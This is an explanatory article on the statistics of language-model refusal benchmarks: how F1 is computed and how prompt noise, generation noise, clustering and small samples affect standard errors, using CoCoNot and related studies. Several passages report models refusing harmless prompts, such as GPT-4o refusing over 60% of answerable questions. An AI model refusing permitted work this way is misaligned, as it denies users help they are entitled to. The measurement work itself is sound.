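# Standard errors and decimal places in language-model refusal benchmarks

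## What a refusal benchmark measures and how its F1 score is computed

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Developers train most models to decline some prompts, such as requests for help with a crime or questions about events after the training data ends. A reply that declines is called a refusal. A trained model may still answer a prompt it should decline, or decline a harmless one, which is called a false refusal.

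A refusal benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts and a grading rule to test whether a model refuses what it should and answers what it should. Researchers use these benchmarks to rank models and to choose between finetuning recipes, which are the data, method and settings used to train an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of examples. They often report the result as a single F1 score per model, to two or three decimal places. How informative those decimals are depends on how the score was produced.

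### From prompts to labels

A refusal benchmark needs prompts that a model should refuse and contrast prompts, which look similar but should be answered. *Refuse without Refusal* gives the examples "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that refuses because of the word "shoot" will refuse both.

On a benchmark without contrast prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions paired with a source passage and altered the question or the passage, sometimes so slightly that a competent model should still answer and sometimes so badly that it should refuse. On the single-document version, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made and had a high F1 score for detecting defects, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it should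 have answered.

The people who build a benchmark decide which prompts a model should refuse and which it should answer. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts every refusal of a benign task as an error, even if the text involved is unpleasant, so a model that declines to translate a hateful message gets that item wrong. Someone else could reasonably decide that the model should refuse the same prompt.

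The model under test then responds to each prompt. Usually, the software picks each successive piece of text at random, weighted by probabilities the model computes, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and an answer the next.

Each response now needs a label, "refusal" or "answer". This is easy if the model has a fixed sentence to refuse with. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) sets one such sentence for models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and a program can search for it. Free-form responses are harder to label. One simple method is a filter that searches for stock refusal phrases. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) includes a hand check of one such filter, which found that 63 of the 67 flagged responses were refusals. The other four had a refusal phrase in the middle of a substantive answer.

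Many researchers therefore use a second language model, called a judge, to label each response. Judges make mistakes, and they also need a rule for what counts as a refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* has its judge sort responses into three classes: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal, where the response offers alternatives without answering the original question. Both classes of refusal count as refusals. Counting only direct refusals could give a lower refusal rate for the same responses.

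One pass of the whole benchmark, with one generated response per prompt and one grade per response, is a run.

### The running case: refusal tokens on CoCoNot

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) went through all of these steps in *Refusal Tokens* and published the rates as well as the F1 scores, so their study is a good detailed example. They finetuned Meta's Llama-3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to refuse certain kinds of prompt. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, typically a word or part of one. In some of their recipes, they put a special token that stands for refusal in front of the training responses that refuse. A model finetuned this way produces the token before it declines, and its operator can raise or lower the token's probability without further training to get more or fewer refusals. Other recipes left the token out for comparison.

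Jain and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to refuse and 379 contrast prompts from CoCoNot, a test set that Brahman and colleagues released in 2024. The prompts to refuse fall into five categories, only one of which is about safety. The other four are requests that are incomplete or rest on a false assumption, requests the model cannot fulfil, questions with no settled answer, and requests that treat the model as a person with a body or feelings. The judge was Llama-3.1 70B, a larger model than the one tested but from the same family.

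*Refusal Tokens* appeared in 2024 at SafeGenAi, a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and was revised in August 2025. Its scores are for small open models of that period and don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, but the arithmetic behind the scores hasn't changed.

### Counts, precision, recall and F1

After a run, each prompt falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model should have refused and whether the judge classified its response as a refusal. Refusal is the "positive" class, which means only that it is the behavior the score measures, not that refusing is good.

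- A true positive (TP) is a refusal of a prompt that the model should refuse.
- A false negative (FN) is an answer to a prompt that the model should refuse, in other words a missed refusal.
- A false positive (FP) is a refusal of a contrast prompt, so it is a false refusal.
- A true negative (TN) is an answer to a contrast prompt.

Precision is the share of the model's refusals that were right, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of prompts to refuse that the model did refuse, TP/(TP + FN). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

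F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model can't make up for very poor precision with perfect recall.

One of the finetuned models in Jain and colleagues has an F1 of 0.940 and refuses 13.3% of the contrast prompts. Those two numbers are enough to rebuild its count table, at least approximately. 13.3% of 379 is 50.4 false refusals. There are 1,000 prompts to refuse, so TP + FN = 1,000, and the formula becomes F1 = 2TP/(TP + FP + 1,000). Solving for TP gives 0.940 × 1,050.4/1.060, or about 931.5. With 50 false refusals, both 931 and 932 correct refusals give an F1 that rounds to 0.940. Taking 932:

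| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts to refuse | 932 (TP) | 68 (FN) | 1,000 |
| Contrast prompts | 50 (FP) | 329 (TN) | 379 |

Precision is 932/982 = 0.949, recall is 932/1,000 = 0.932, and F1 comes to 0.9405.

The published rate of 13.3% doesn't match any whole number of false refusals out of 379, since 50 gives 13.2% and 51 gives 13.5%. The rate may be an average over several runs, or a few contrast prompts may be missing from the count (50 out of 376 would give 13.3%). The discrepancy is too small to matter for the table, but its cause is worth knowing because an average over several runs has a smaller error than a single run.

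Jain and colleagues call false refusals "Type II errors". In statistics, a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative, so with refusal as the positive class, a false refusal is a Type I error. A reader who followed their label would swap the 50 and the 68. F1 would not change, because its formula uses FP and FN only as a sum, but precision and recall would be wrong.

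The choice of positive class matters much more. Mishra and colleagues compute F1 both ways, once for refusing and once for answering. For the model in the table above, the same responses give an F1 of 0.940 for refusing but only 0.848 for answering (2 × 329 / (2 × 329 + 68 + 50)). The score for answering is lower because the 118 errors are large relative to 329 correct answers but small relative to 932 correct refusals.

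For the same reason, an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of prompts. On CoCoNot, a model that refused every prompt would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1,000/1,379, giving an F1 of 0.841, only about 0.1 below the model in the table. The benchmark of Mishra and colleagues has 128 examples to refuse and 608 to answer, so a model that refused everything would score 0.296 there. The mix also helps explain GPT-4o's result in *RefusalBench*. The single-document test has roughly two prompts to refuse for each one to answer. At that ratio, a model that fails to refuse 4.3% of the prompts it should refuse and wrongly refuses 60% of the rest still has an F1 of about 0.85.

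Accuracy, the share of all prompts the model handles correctly, also has this problem. A model that answers every question would have an F1 of zero for refusing, but Mishra and colleagues point out that it would be 82.6% accurate on their benchmark.

### Standard deviation, standard error and 95% interval

Suppose someone runs the whole benchmark five times on one checkpoint (a set of trained weights) and gets F1 scores of 0.938, 0.941, 0.940, 0.943 and 0.938. The mean of these invented scores is 0.940.

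The standard deviation describes the spread of the individual scores. We compute it by adding up the squared distances of the scores from the mean, dividing by one less than the number of scores, and taking the square root. Here the squared distances add up to 0.000018. Dividing by 4 gives 0.0000045, and the square root of that is 0.0021. A single run's score on this benchmark is therefore typically about 0.002 from the mean.

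The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation the estimate would have if one repeated the measurement many times. For the mean of five independent runs, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of five, which is 0.0021/2.236, or 0.0009. For the score from a single run, it is the full 0.0021. More runs reduce the standard error of the mean, while the standard deviation of the individual scores settles toward a fixed value.

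A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. With plenty of data, it extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. With only five runs, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the multiplier is 2.78, from Student's t distribution. The interval here is 0.937 to 0.943. The true value is the average score over endlessly many runs of the same checkpoint on the same prompts with the same judge. If that judge is too lenient, more runs will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

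One can also compute an interval from the counts alone, without repeating any measurements, by treating the items as a random sample from a larger population. *Refusal Is Not Scored* does this for its phrase filter, which had a precision of 63/67, or 0.94, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.98. That interval matches a standard 95% calculation for 63 successes in 67 tries. It is wide because 67 is a small sample, and it extends further below 0.94 than above it because a proportion can't exceed 1. The calculation treats only the selection of responses for checking as random.

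In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain and colleagues report F1 scores to three decimal places on the grounds that the standard error "is measured to be below 0.002". The five invented runs would meet that condition if the published score were their mean, and would just fail it if the score came from one of them. Mishra and colleagues, whose test set is about half the size of CoCoNot's, treat any difference below 0.034 as uninformative, because that is their 95% half-width for a score that averages one value between 0 and 1 per example. (The textbook worst case, 1.96 × 0.5/√736, is slightly larger, 0.036.) Divided by 1.96, their figure corresponds to a standard error of about 0.017, more than eight times the limit in *Refusal Tokens*. The two numbers need not conflict. Mishra and colleagues generate their responses with the randomness switched off, and their margin allows for a different draw of questions.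 The 0.002 could reflect variation across repeated responses to the same prompts, repeated judge labels on the same responses, different choices of the 1,379 prompts, or repeated finetuning runs, and there is no reason to expect the same standard error from each.

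## The choice of prompts as a source of error

The model refuses 932 of the 1,000 prompts it should refuse, according to the count table derived from Jain and colleagues' scores. If Brahman and colleagues had written a different 1,000 prompts for CoCoNot to the same specification, the same model might have refused 925 of them, or 940. Prompt noise is the variation in a score that comes from which prompts happen to be in the benchmark. Whether it belongs in the error bar depends on what someone wants to learn from the score.

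### When prompts count as a sample

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. The score then estimates the model's average over that population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes the same idea as swapping the questions for another, equally good set, on which the model would have scored a little differently. For a refusal benchmark, the population is something like "requests of this kind".

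If only the prompts in the file matter, the choice of prompts adds no error. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Similarly, a company might keep a list of 200 requests that its chatbot must decline, and run the list before every release. Because the company wants to know only about those 200 requests, the only sources of error are randomness in the responses and mistakes in the grading.

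Another, more general argument for treating the prompts as fixed is that nobody drew CoCoNot's prompts at random from a larger population. The test set follows a taxonomy of five categories and 26 subcategories. One could not sample from all possible requests that rest on a false assumption, for example, because no list of them exists. The super-population is imaginary, so an interval that relies on it has no exact meaning.

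This is a fair objection, but a score that leaves out prompt noise supports no claim about any other prompt. Jain and colleagues conclude that training with a refusal token makes a model better at refusing. That is a claim about how models treat requests, and few readers would care about it if it held only for 1,379 particular prompts. For a claim like this, a rough allowance for prompt noise is better than none.

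Occasionally, the prompts are a random sample from a known population. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) introduces a collection of 5,717 safety prompts in Kazakh and tests GPT-4o on 1,001 of them, with 91 chosen at random from each of 11 categories. The model refused 28.2%. Another random seed would have picked other prompts and given a different rate. A sampling error for this rate covers only the uncertainty from testing 1,001 prompts instead of all 5,717, not any difference between the collection and what Kazakh speakers actually ask chatbots.

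### Why reruns cannot show prompt noise

Each time a prompt is run through the model and the judge, it scores 1 (refusal) or 0 (answer). As the number of runs grows, the share of responses labeled as refusals approaches p, the prompt's expected score. This value is close to 1 for some prompts, close to 0 for others, and in between for a few.

The law of total variance splits the variance of these scores into two parts:

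variance of a score = variance of p across prompts + average of p(1 − p) within prompts

Miller and Wang both split the variance in scores into variance across prompts, which produces prompt noise, and variance within prompts, which arises when the model responds differently to the same prompt or the judge grades the same response differently. Dividing each part by the number of prompts gives its contribution to the variance of the benchmark's average. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two contributions.

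Rerunning a benchmark on the same prompts cannot reveal prompt noise, because each prompt's refusal probability, p, stays the same. For example, a hypothetical model A always refuses 932 of the 1,000 prompts and always answers the other 68, while a hypothetical model B has a 93.2% chance of refusing each prompt. Model A's refusal rate is exactly 93.2% on every rerun, while model B's has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. If each run used a new random sample of 1,000 prompts, both models' rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and all of model A's variation would be prompt noise.

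Estimating prompt noise requires measuring how scores differ between prompts. Separating it from the variation within prompts requires several responses per prompt. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs.

Refusal results sometimes come with the same kind of error bar. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 56.3% ± 5.1 for an open base model (one not trained to follow instructions) on the 200 unsafe prompts of the test set XSTest. The 5.1 is a standard deviation across eight runs of the same 200 prompts. It is a good measure of how much the model's refusal rate varies on those prompts, but it doesn't show how much the rate would change with another 200.

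Switching off the randomness in a model's responses makes reruns identical, but it doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. In an example from Miller, p, the probability of a given response to a prompt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance across prompts is 1/12 and the variance within prompts is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. If the model instead always gives its more likely response, every p becomes 0 or 1. The variance within prompts disappears, but the variance across prompts triples to 1/4, so the total stays the same. Wang found a similar pattern when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. With little randomness, most of the noise came from the questions, and with more randomness, most came from the responses, while the total stayed about the same. Reducing randomness can also change the score itself, from 2/3 to 3/4 in another of Miller's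 examples, and he advises against doing so to reduce noise.

### The standard error of a refusal rate

When each prompt scores 0 or 1, the two parts of the variance always add up to r(1 − r), where r is the overall refusal rate. The binomial standard error is therefore

SE = √(r(1 − r)/n)

for n independent prompts with one response each. It already contains both prompt noise and the variation within prompts, so there is no need to add the spread between reruns on top. For a rate averaged over several runs it is somewhat too large, because averaging reduces the part that comes from within prompts.

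For the prompts to refuse in the running case, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.932 × 0.068/1,000) = 0.0080, or 0.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 91.6% to 94.8%. For the contrast prompts, it gives √(0.133 × 0.867/379) = 0.0174, or 1.7 points, with an interval from 9.9% to 16.7%. The standard error for the contrast prompts is larger mainly because there are fewer of them; with 1,000, it would be 1.1 points.

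The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. Reducing the standard error of the 93.2% rate to 0.002, the limit that Jain and colleagues give for F1, would take about 16,000 prompts that the model should refuse.

The rates for single categories are much less certain. Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's benchmark collection, includes a version of CoCoNot. Its documentation, *The Art of Saying No*, gives compliance rates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o in each category. One can infer the category sizes from these rates, which all correspond to whole numbers of prompts if the categories have 395, 225, 157, 142 and 82 prompts. These sizes add up to 1,001, the number of prompts to refuse in that version. (Jain and colleagues give 1,000.) As a further check, weighting Jain and colleagues' five category rates by these sizes gives 93.2%, the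 same recall as in the count table.

| Category | Prompts (inferred) | Refusal rate | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 395 | 99.5% | 0.4 |
| Incomplete or false assumption | 225 | 90.7% | 1.9 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 157 | 90.4% | 2.4 |
| No settled answer | 142 | 85.8% | 2.9 |
| Treats the model as a person | 82 | 87.8% | 3.6 |

The table also shows an effect of prompt choice that the standard errors don't include. Safety prompts make up 39% of the prompts to refuse, and the model refuses a very high share of them. If the five categories counted equally, as the categories do in *KZ-SafetyPrompts*, the model's refusal rate would be 90.8% instead of 93.2%. This gap is three times the standard error, and it comes from the chosen mix of prompts, so a new random draw with the same mix would reproduce it.

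### Templates, paraphrases and matched sets

The binomial formula assumes that prompts are independent draws. Benchmarks often break this assumption by including prompts that fill one template with different details or paraphrase the same request. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so ten variants carry less information than ten unrelated prompts.

The clustered standard error corrects for this. Miller takes the formula from the social sciences:

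SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts i and j in the same group. A product is positive when both prompts score above the mean or both below it. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the m prompts in each group always get the same label, the standard error is √m times the ordinary one, as though each group were a single prompt.

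Miller computed both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, where each school mathematics problem appears in ten languages. It would have been √10, or about 3.2, if a model had solved each problem either in all ten languages or in none. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. None of the three is a refusal benchmark, and the differences between them suggest that a ratio from one test can't be applied to another.

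One refusal example is a benchmark of biology prompts by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), also called *RefusalBench* but unrelated to the one by Muhamed and colleagues. It has 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three. The prompts in a bundle pose the same protein-design task but differ in the target, which is a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly regulated group of pathogens and toxins. The team collected five responses per prompt from each of 19 models.

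Five responses to the same prompt also form a group, and Miller warns against treating them as separate questions. Weidener and colleagues do treat them that way in their intervals for single models. Claude Opus 4.5 refused in 32.9% of its 235 responses to the harmless prompts, with an interval of 27.2% to 39.2%. But those responses came from only 47 prompts, and the repeats seem to add very little information. When the team compared Opus 4.5 with its successor Opus 4.6 response by response, the two differed in only 6 of 703 cases across all three kinds of prompt, so the labels can hardly vary much between repeats of one model. Counting 47 prompts instead of 235 responses gives an interval of roughly 21% to 47%, more than twice as wide.

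That wider interval is the right one for a claim about harmless protein-design requests in general. Both it and the published interval are too wide for a claim about these 47 prompts alone, because the model's behavior on them hardly varies from run to run.

The team did use clustered errors for a different question, whether Anthropic's models refuse more than others. They estimate that the odds of a refusal are 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. Grouping the responses by prompt gives an interval from 14.6 to 30.3, and grouping them by model gives 5.7 to 77.6. Weidener and colleagues rightly prefer the wider interval, because the comparison involves 18 models, four of them Anthropic's, and using more prompts would not increase the number of models. Researchers should group responses by whatever would change if someone repeated the study.

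The team did not group the prompts by bundle. Grouping them could raise the standard error of a refusal rate over all 141 prompts by a factor of up to √3, or 1.7, compared with treating the prompts as independent. For the difference between the refusal rates on dangerous and harmless prompts, grouping can instead reduce the standard error, because whatever the shared task adds to both rates cancels out. The team's intervals for this difference treat the two rates as independent, although every bundle contributes a prompt to each.

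Sometimes all the prompts share text, such as a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's request. In a side test on 36 of the prompts, DeepSeek R1 refused in 15.0% of responses without a system prompt and in 4.4% with one that described the user as a credentialed researcher. If a benchmark uses one system prompt throughout, its data can't be used to estimate how a different wording would change the refusal rate.

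### Small sets and rates near 0 or 100%

The usual 95% interval assumes that the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the interval on small samples. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, 92.5% of the intervals contained it, instead of 95%.

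That shortfall is modest, but it is an average over all true rates. The interval does worse near 100%, where refusal rates on clearly harmful prompts tend to be. A model that refuses 98% of such prompts has a 13% chance of refusing all 100 in a 100-prompt test. In that case, the binomial standard error is √(1 × 0/100) = 0, and the interval is the single point 100%, which misses the true rate. Over many such tests, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

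Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for independent prompts. The Wilson interval consists of all the true rates that are within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from the candidate true rate and not from the observed one. For k refusals of n prompts it works out as

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

When the model refuses every prompt, the lower end is n/(n + 3.84). The other option is a Bayesian interval. If we treat all true rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing the data, updating on the data gives a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it.

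A Bayesian interval depends on the starting assumption, but with hundreds of prompts a flat one has little influence. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation becomes safe. They see little reason to look for one, because the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse for large samples. For the 932 refusals of 1,000 prompts, the Wilson interval is 91.5% to 94.6%, almost the same as before.

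Neither replacement fixes dependence between prompts. In the simulations with grouped questions, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow for small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. The biology benchmark includes a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Seven models refused in all 75 of their responses, and Weidener and colleagues give a Wilson interval that starts at 95.1%, just above the target. With 15 prompts as the sample size, the interval starts at 15/18.84, or 79.6%. Establishing a 95% refusal rate for prompts of this kind would take at least 73 independent prompts without a failure.

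CoCoNot's safety category is large enough to give a narrower interval. In one setting, Jain and colleagues made the model refuse whenever the probability of its refusal token exceeded 0.1, and they report a safety refusal rate of 1.00. If the model refused every prompt in the category, whose inferred size is 395, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval starts at 395/398.84, or 99.0%, and the Bayesian one at 99.1%. The data are compatible with a model that answers almost one in a hundred safety prompts of this kind. A model that answers one in 200 would refuse all 395 about 14% of the time.

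The printed 1.00 may also be rounded. It has two decimals, whereas most other rates in the table have three, and 394 refusals out of 395 (0.997) would print as 1.00 to two decimals. With that one failure, the lower bound of the Wilson interval would be 98.6%.

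## Repeated generation: how much a model's refusals vary between runs

Generation noise is the variation in a score that comes from the model giving different responses to the same prompt. For example, a model that refuses all 395 safety prompts in one run may answer one of them in the next. Unlike prompt noise, generation noise can be measured directly by rerunning the benchmark.

A single response to a prompt with refusal probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). This is zero for a prompt that the model always refuses or always answers, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. A run averages one response from each of n prompts. If the responses are independent, the refusal rate from one run has the standard deviation

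SD = √(w/n)

where w is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts. The mean of K runs has a standard error of √(w/(nK)). If a model always responds the same way to 900 of 1,000 prompts and refuses the other 100 half the time, w is 0.025 and the refusal rate of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. These formulas treat the prompts as fixed, so they leave out prompt noise.

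Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, models safety failures in the same way and warns that independence is only an approximation. Responses from one server at one time may be affected by the same disturbance, which would make the real uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

### Estimating the noise

With K responses to a prompt, the obvious estimate of p is the share of refusals, p̂. But p̂(1 − p̂) is on average too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K, because p̂ comes from the same few responses whose spread it is supposed to measure. The corrected estimate for one prompt is

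K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

and its average over all prompts estimates w. For five responses, it is 0 if they all agree, 0.2 if they split four to one, and 0.3 if they split three to two. Two responses per prompt are enough for an unbiased estimate, since the errors for single prompts average out over a large benchmark. If the judge grades each response separately, w also includes any inconsistency in the judge's labels.

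A cruder method is to run the benchmark K times and compute the standard deviation of the K scores. Wang compares the two methods in a simulation with 100 prompts and five responses to each, where every response is a coin flip. Both are right on average, but the estimate from whole-run scores has a variance about 500 times as large because it uses only five scores, while the other method pools measurements of spread from all 100 prompts.

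A standard deviation estimated from five runs is very uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by the true variance, has a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.484 to 11.14. The true standard deviation is therefore between √(4/11.14) = 0.6 and √(4/0.484) = 2.9 times the estimate, with 95% confidence. For the five invented runs, which have a standard deviation of 0.0021, the interval is 0.0013 to 0.0061. With three runs, the interval widens to 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate.

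The same problem affects any source of variation with only a few examples. In a tutorial with simulated ratings, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) estimates the variance between four wordings of a grading prompt as 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

Jain and colleagues report a standard error below 0.002, measured "after both generation and evaluation", which suggests that they repeated both the responses and the grading on the same prompts. If they used the spread of five run scores, an estimate just below 0.002 would be compatible with a true value of almost 0.006, and only an estimate below 0.0007 would rule out a true value above 0.002. The same limits apply whether they mean the standard deviation of single runs or the standard error of the mean, because dividing by √5 shrinks the estimate and its interval by the same factor. If the published score comes from one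 run, though, the relevant figure is the standard deviation, even if the researchers did four more runs to measure the spread.

The spread of whole-run scores can still help check whether responses are independent. If a disturbance pushes many responses in a run the same way, the scores will vary more than the responses to single prompts would predict. A possible case is the 56.3% refusal rate in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, which had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across eight runs of 200 prompts. With independent responses, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.563 × 0.437/200), or 3.5 points, reached only if every prompt had the same refusal probability p. An estimate from eight runs can be about 1.5 times too high by chance, so the excess could just about be due to chance, or it could be due to a disturbance shared by responses within each run.

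### How often repeated responses agree

Jain and colleagues measured consistency for two of their finetuned models, one with the refusal token and one without. They generated five responses to each of the 1,379 CoCoNot prompts and counted how often all five were refusals or all five were answers. The five responses matched on 87% of prompts for the model with the token and 81% for the model without it.

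To turn these figures into a variance, we have to assume a distribution for p. Suppose that p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 for some "unsettled" prompts and that the model always responds the same way to the rest. Five responses to an unsettled prompt are then equally likely to contain any number of refusals from zero to five, so they all agree a third of the time. If 13% of prompts get mixed responses, 19.5% must be unsettled. The average of p(1 − p) over an even spread is 1/6, so w is 0.195/6, or about 0.033. For the model without the token, 28.5% of prompts are unsettled and w is about 0.048.

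The result doesn't depend much on the assumption. If q = p(1 − p), the probability that five responses are mixed is 5q(1 − q), which is always between 3.75q and 5q. An agreement rate of 87% therefore implies a w between 0.026 and 0.035, no matter how p varies across prompts. For 81%, the range is 0.038 to 0.051.

With the values from the even spread, the share of refusals in a single run of 1,379 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.49 points for the model with the token and 0.59 points for the one without. The mean of five runs has a standard error of 0.22 and 0.26 points, respectively. These figures also apply to the share of correct responses, because each changed label changes whether one response is correct. The same label changes affect F1 differently, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the 0.002.

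In this example, under the same assumption, estimating w from five responses per prompt gives a relative standard error of about 4%, whereas the variance of five run scores has a relative standard error of about 71%.

The six-point gap between the two models is more than four standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. But each percentage comes from a single trained model, and training it again might produce a different percentage. High agreement across repeated generations also doesn't show that a model refuses the right prompts, since a model that refused everything would have perfect agreement.

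Agreement rates fall as the number of responses per prompt rises, because there are more chances for one to differ. Under the even-spread assumption, if Jain and colleagues had generated 20 responses per prompt, all 20 would have agreed for only 82% of prompts with the token and 74% without it.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 responses per prompt from four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The 876 prompts were harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. Larsen used five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the responses are). A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

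| Model | Prompts with at least one differing label | Prompts with fewer than 16 of 20 labels alike | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |

Two features of this design raise the number of differing labels. A change from refusal to partial help counts as a difference, and the 20 responses mix four temperatures, which causes some of the variation. Obviously harmful requests tend to lower the number because they leave less room for doubt than many CoCoNot prompts. Larsen found more consistent labels for prompts with words like "bomb" or "kill", and the prompts with the least consistent labels were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

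Larsen also drew smaller samples from the 20 responses and compared each sample's majority label with that of all 20. The two labels matched for 92.4% of prompts with one response, 95.0% with three, 96.3% with five and 97.8% with ten. Larsen therefore recommends at least three responses per prompt.

That advice makes sense for anyone who needs to know how a model treats a particular prompt. A whole benchmark's score is much more stable, because many of the deviations cancel out. If a random response differs from the majority label 7.6% of the time, w can be at most about 0.076. With 876 prompts, the standard deviation of a run's refusal rate is then at most 0.9 percentage points. Two people who each ran the benchmark once would rarely get refusal rates more than 2.6 points apart. Smaller tests can vary more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, used 100 harmful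 and 100 benign prompts in each condition and found that a rerun changed the difference between the two refusal rates by 1 to 6 points.

Scoring each prompt by its majority label also changes what the score means. Weidener and colleagues label each prompt by the majority of five responses in some of their analyses. If a model refused every prompt with a probability of 80%, its average refusal rate would be 80%, but 94% of prompts would be labeled as refused. A user normally gets one response, so the average is closer to what users experience.

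Larger and newer models are not fully consistent either. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took benign and controversial prompts that six production models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and Anthropic's Opus 5, had refused once, and sent each prompt four more times. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts drew both refusals and other responses. Those counts partly reflect how many prompts each model initially refused, so they are not rates of inconsistency. Consistency depends on both the model and the prompts, so a researcher can't reuse a value of w from another study.

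### How many responses per prompt

As on the biology benchmark, the 6,895 responses (five to each of 1,379 prompts) are not independent observations. A binomial standard error that pools them all is too small for a claim about new prompts, by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. It is too large for a claim about these 1,379 prompts alone.

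Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors by running 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programs with automatic tests. The median ρ was 0.744. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

For a claim about new prompts, extra responses soon stop helping, because they reduce only the variance within prompts. In Miller's example with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, that variance is twice the variance between prompts. With K responses per prompt, the total variance of the score is (1 + 2/K)/3 times what it would be with one response:

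| Responses per prompt | Variance relative to one response | Standard error relative to one response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 6 | 44% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 58% |

Miller advises choosing K so that the variance within prompts, divided by K, is much smaller than the variance between them.

Repetition helps less when most prompts give the same result on every run. Zhou and colleagues found that five runs gave all passes or all failures for about 80% of problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the most variable results. They used a temperature of 0.3, and the narrowing would probably be greater at a higher temperature.

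The refusal models look similar. In the count table, 118 of 1,379 responses are wrong, so the total variance of a correct-or-wrong score is 0.078. If the within-prompt variance, w, is 0.033 for that model, it makes up about 42% of the total, and running each prompt an unlimited number of times would reduce the standard error for new prompts by 24%.

However, the agreement figure may belong to another model. Jain and colleagues report it next to a table of 1,371 responses from a model with a single refusal token, and 78% of those responses are refusals. That rate matches the model they trained without contrast examples, whereas the model in the count table refuses 71% of all prompts. The model without contrast examples makes more errors, so the same w would be only about 29% of its total variance, and the maximum reduction would be 16%. For either model, five responses per prompt would achieve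 more than three quarters of the possible reduction.

A claim about the fixed prompts has no such limit, because its standard error keeps shrinking with the square root of K. Reducing the standard error to 0.002 for the share of correct responses on CoCoNot would take six runs if w is 0.033 and nine if w is 0.048.

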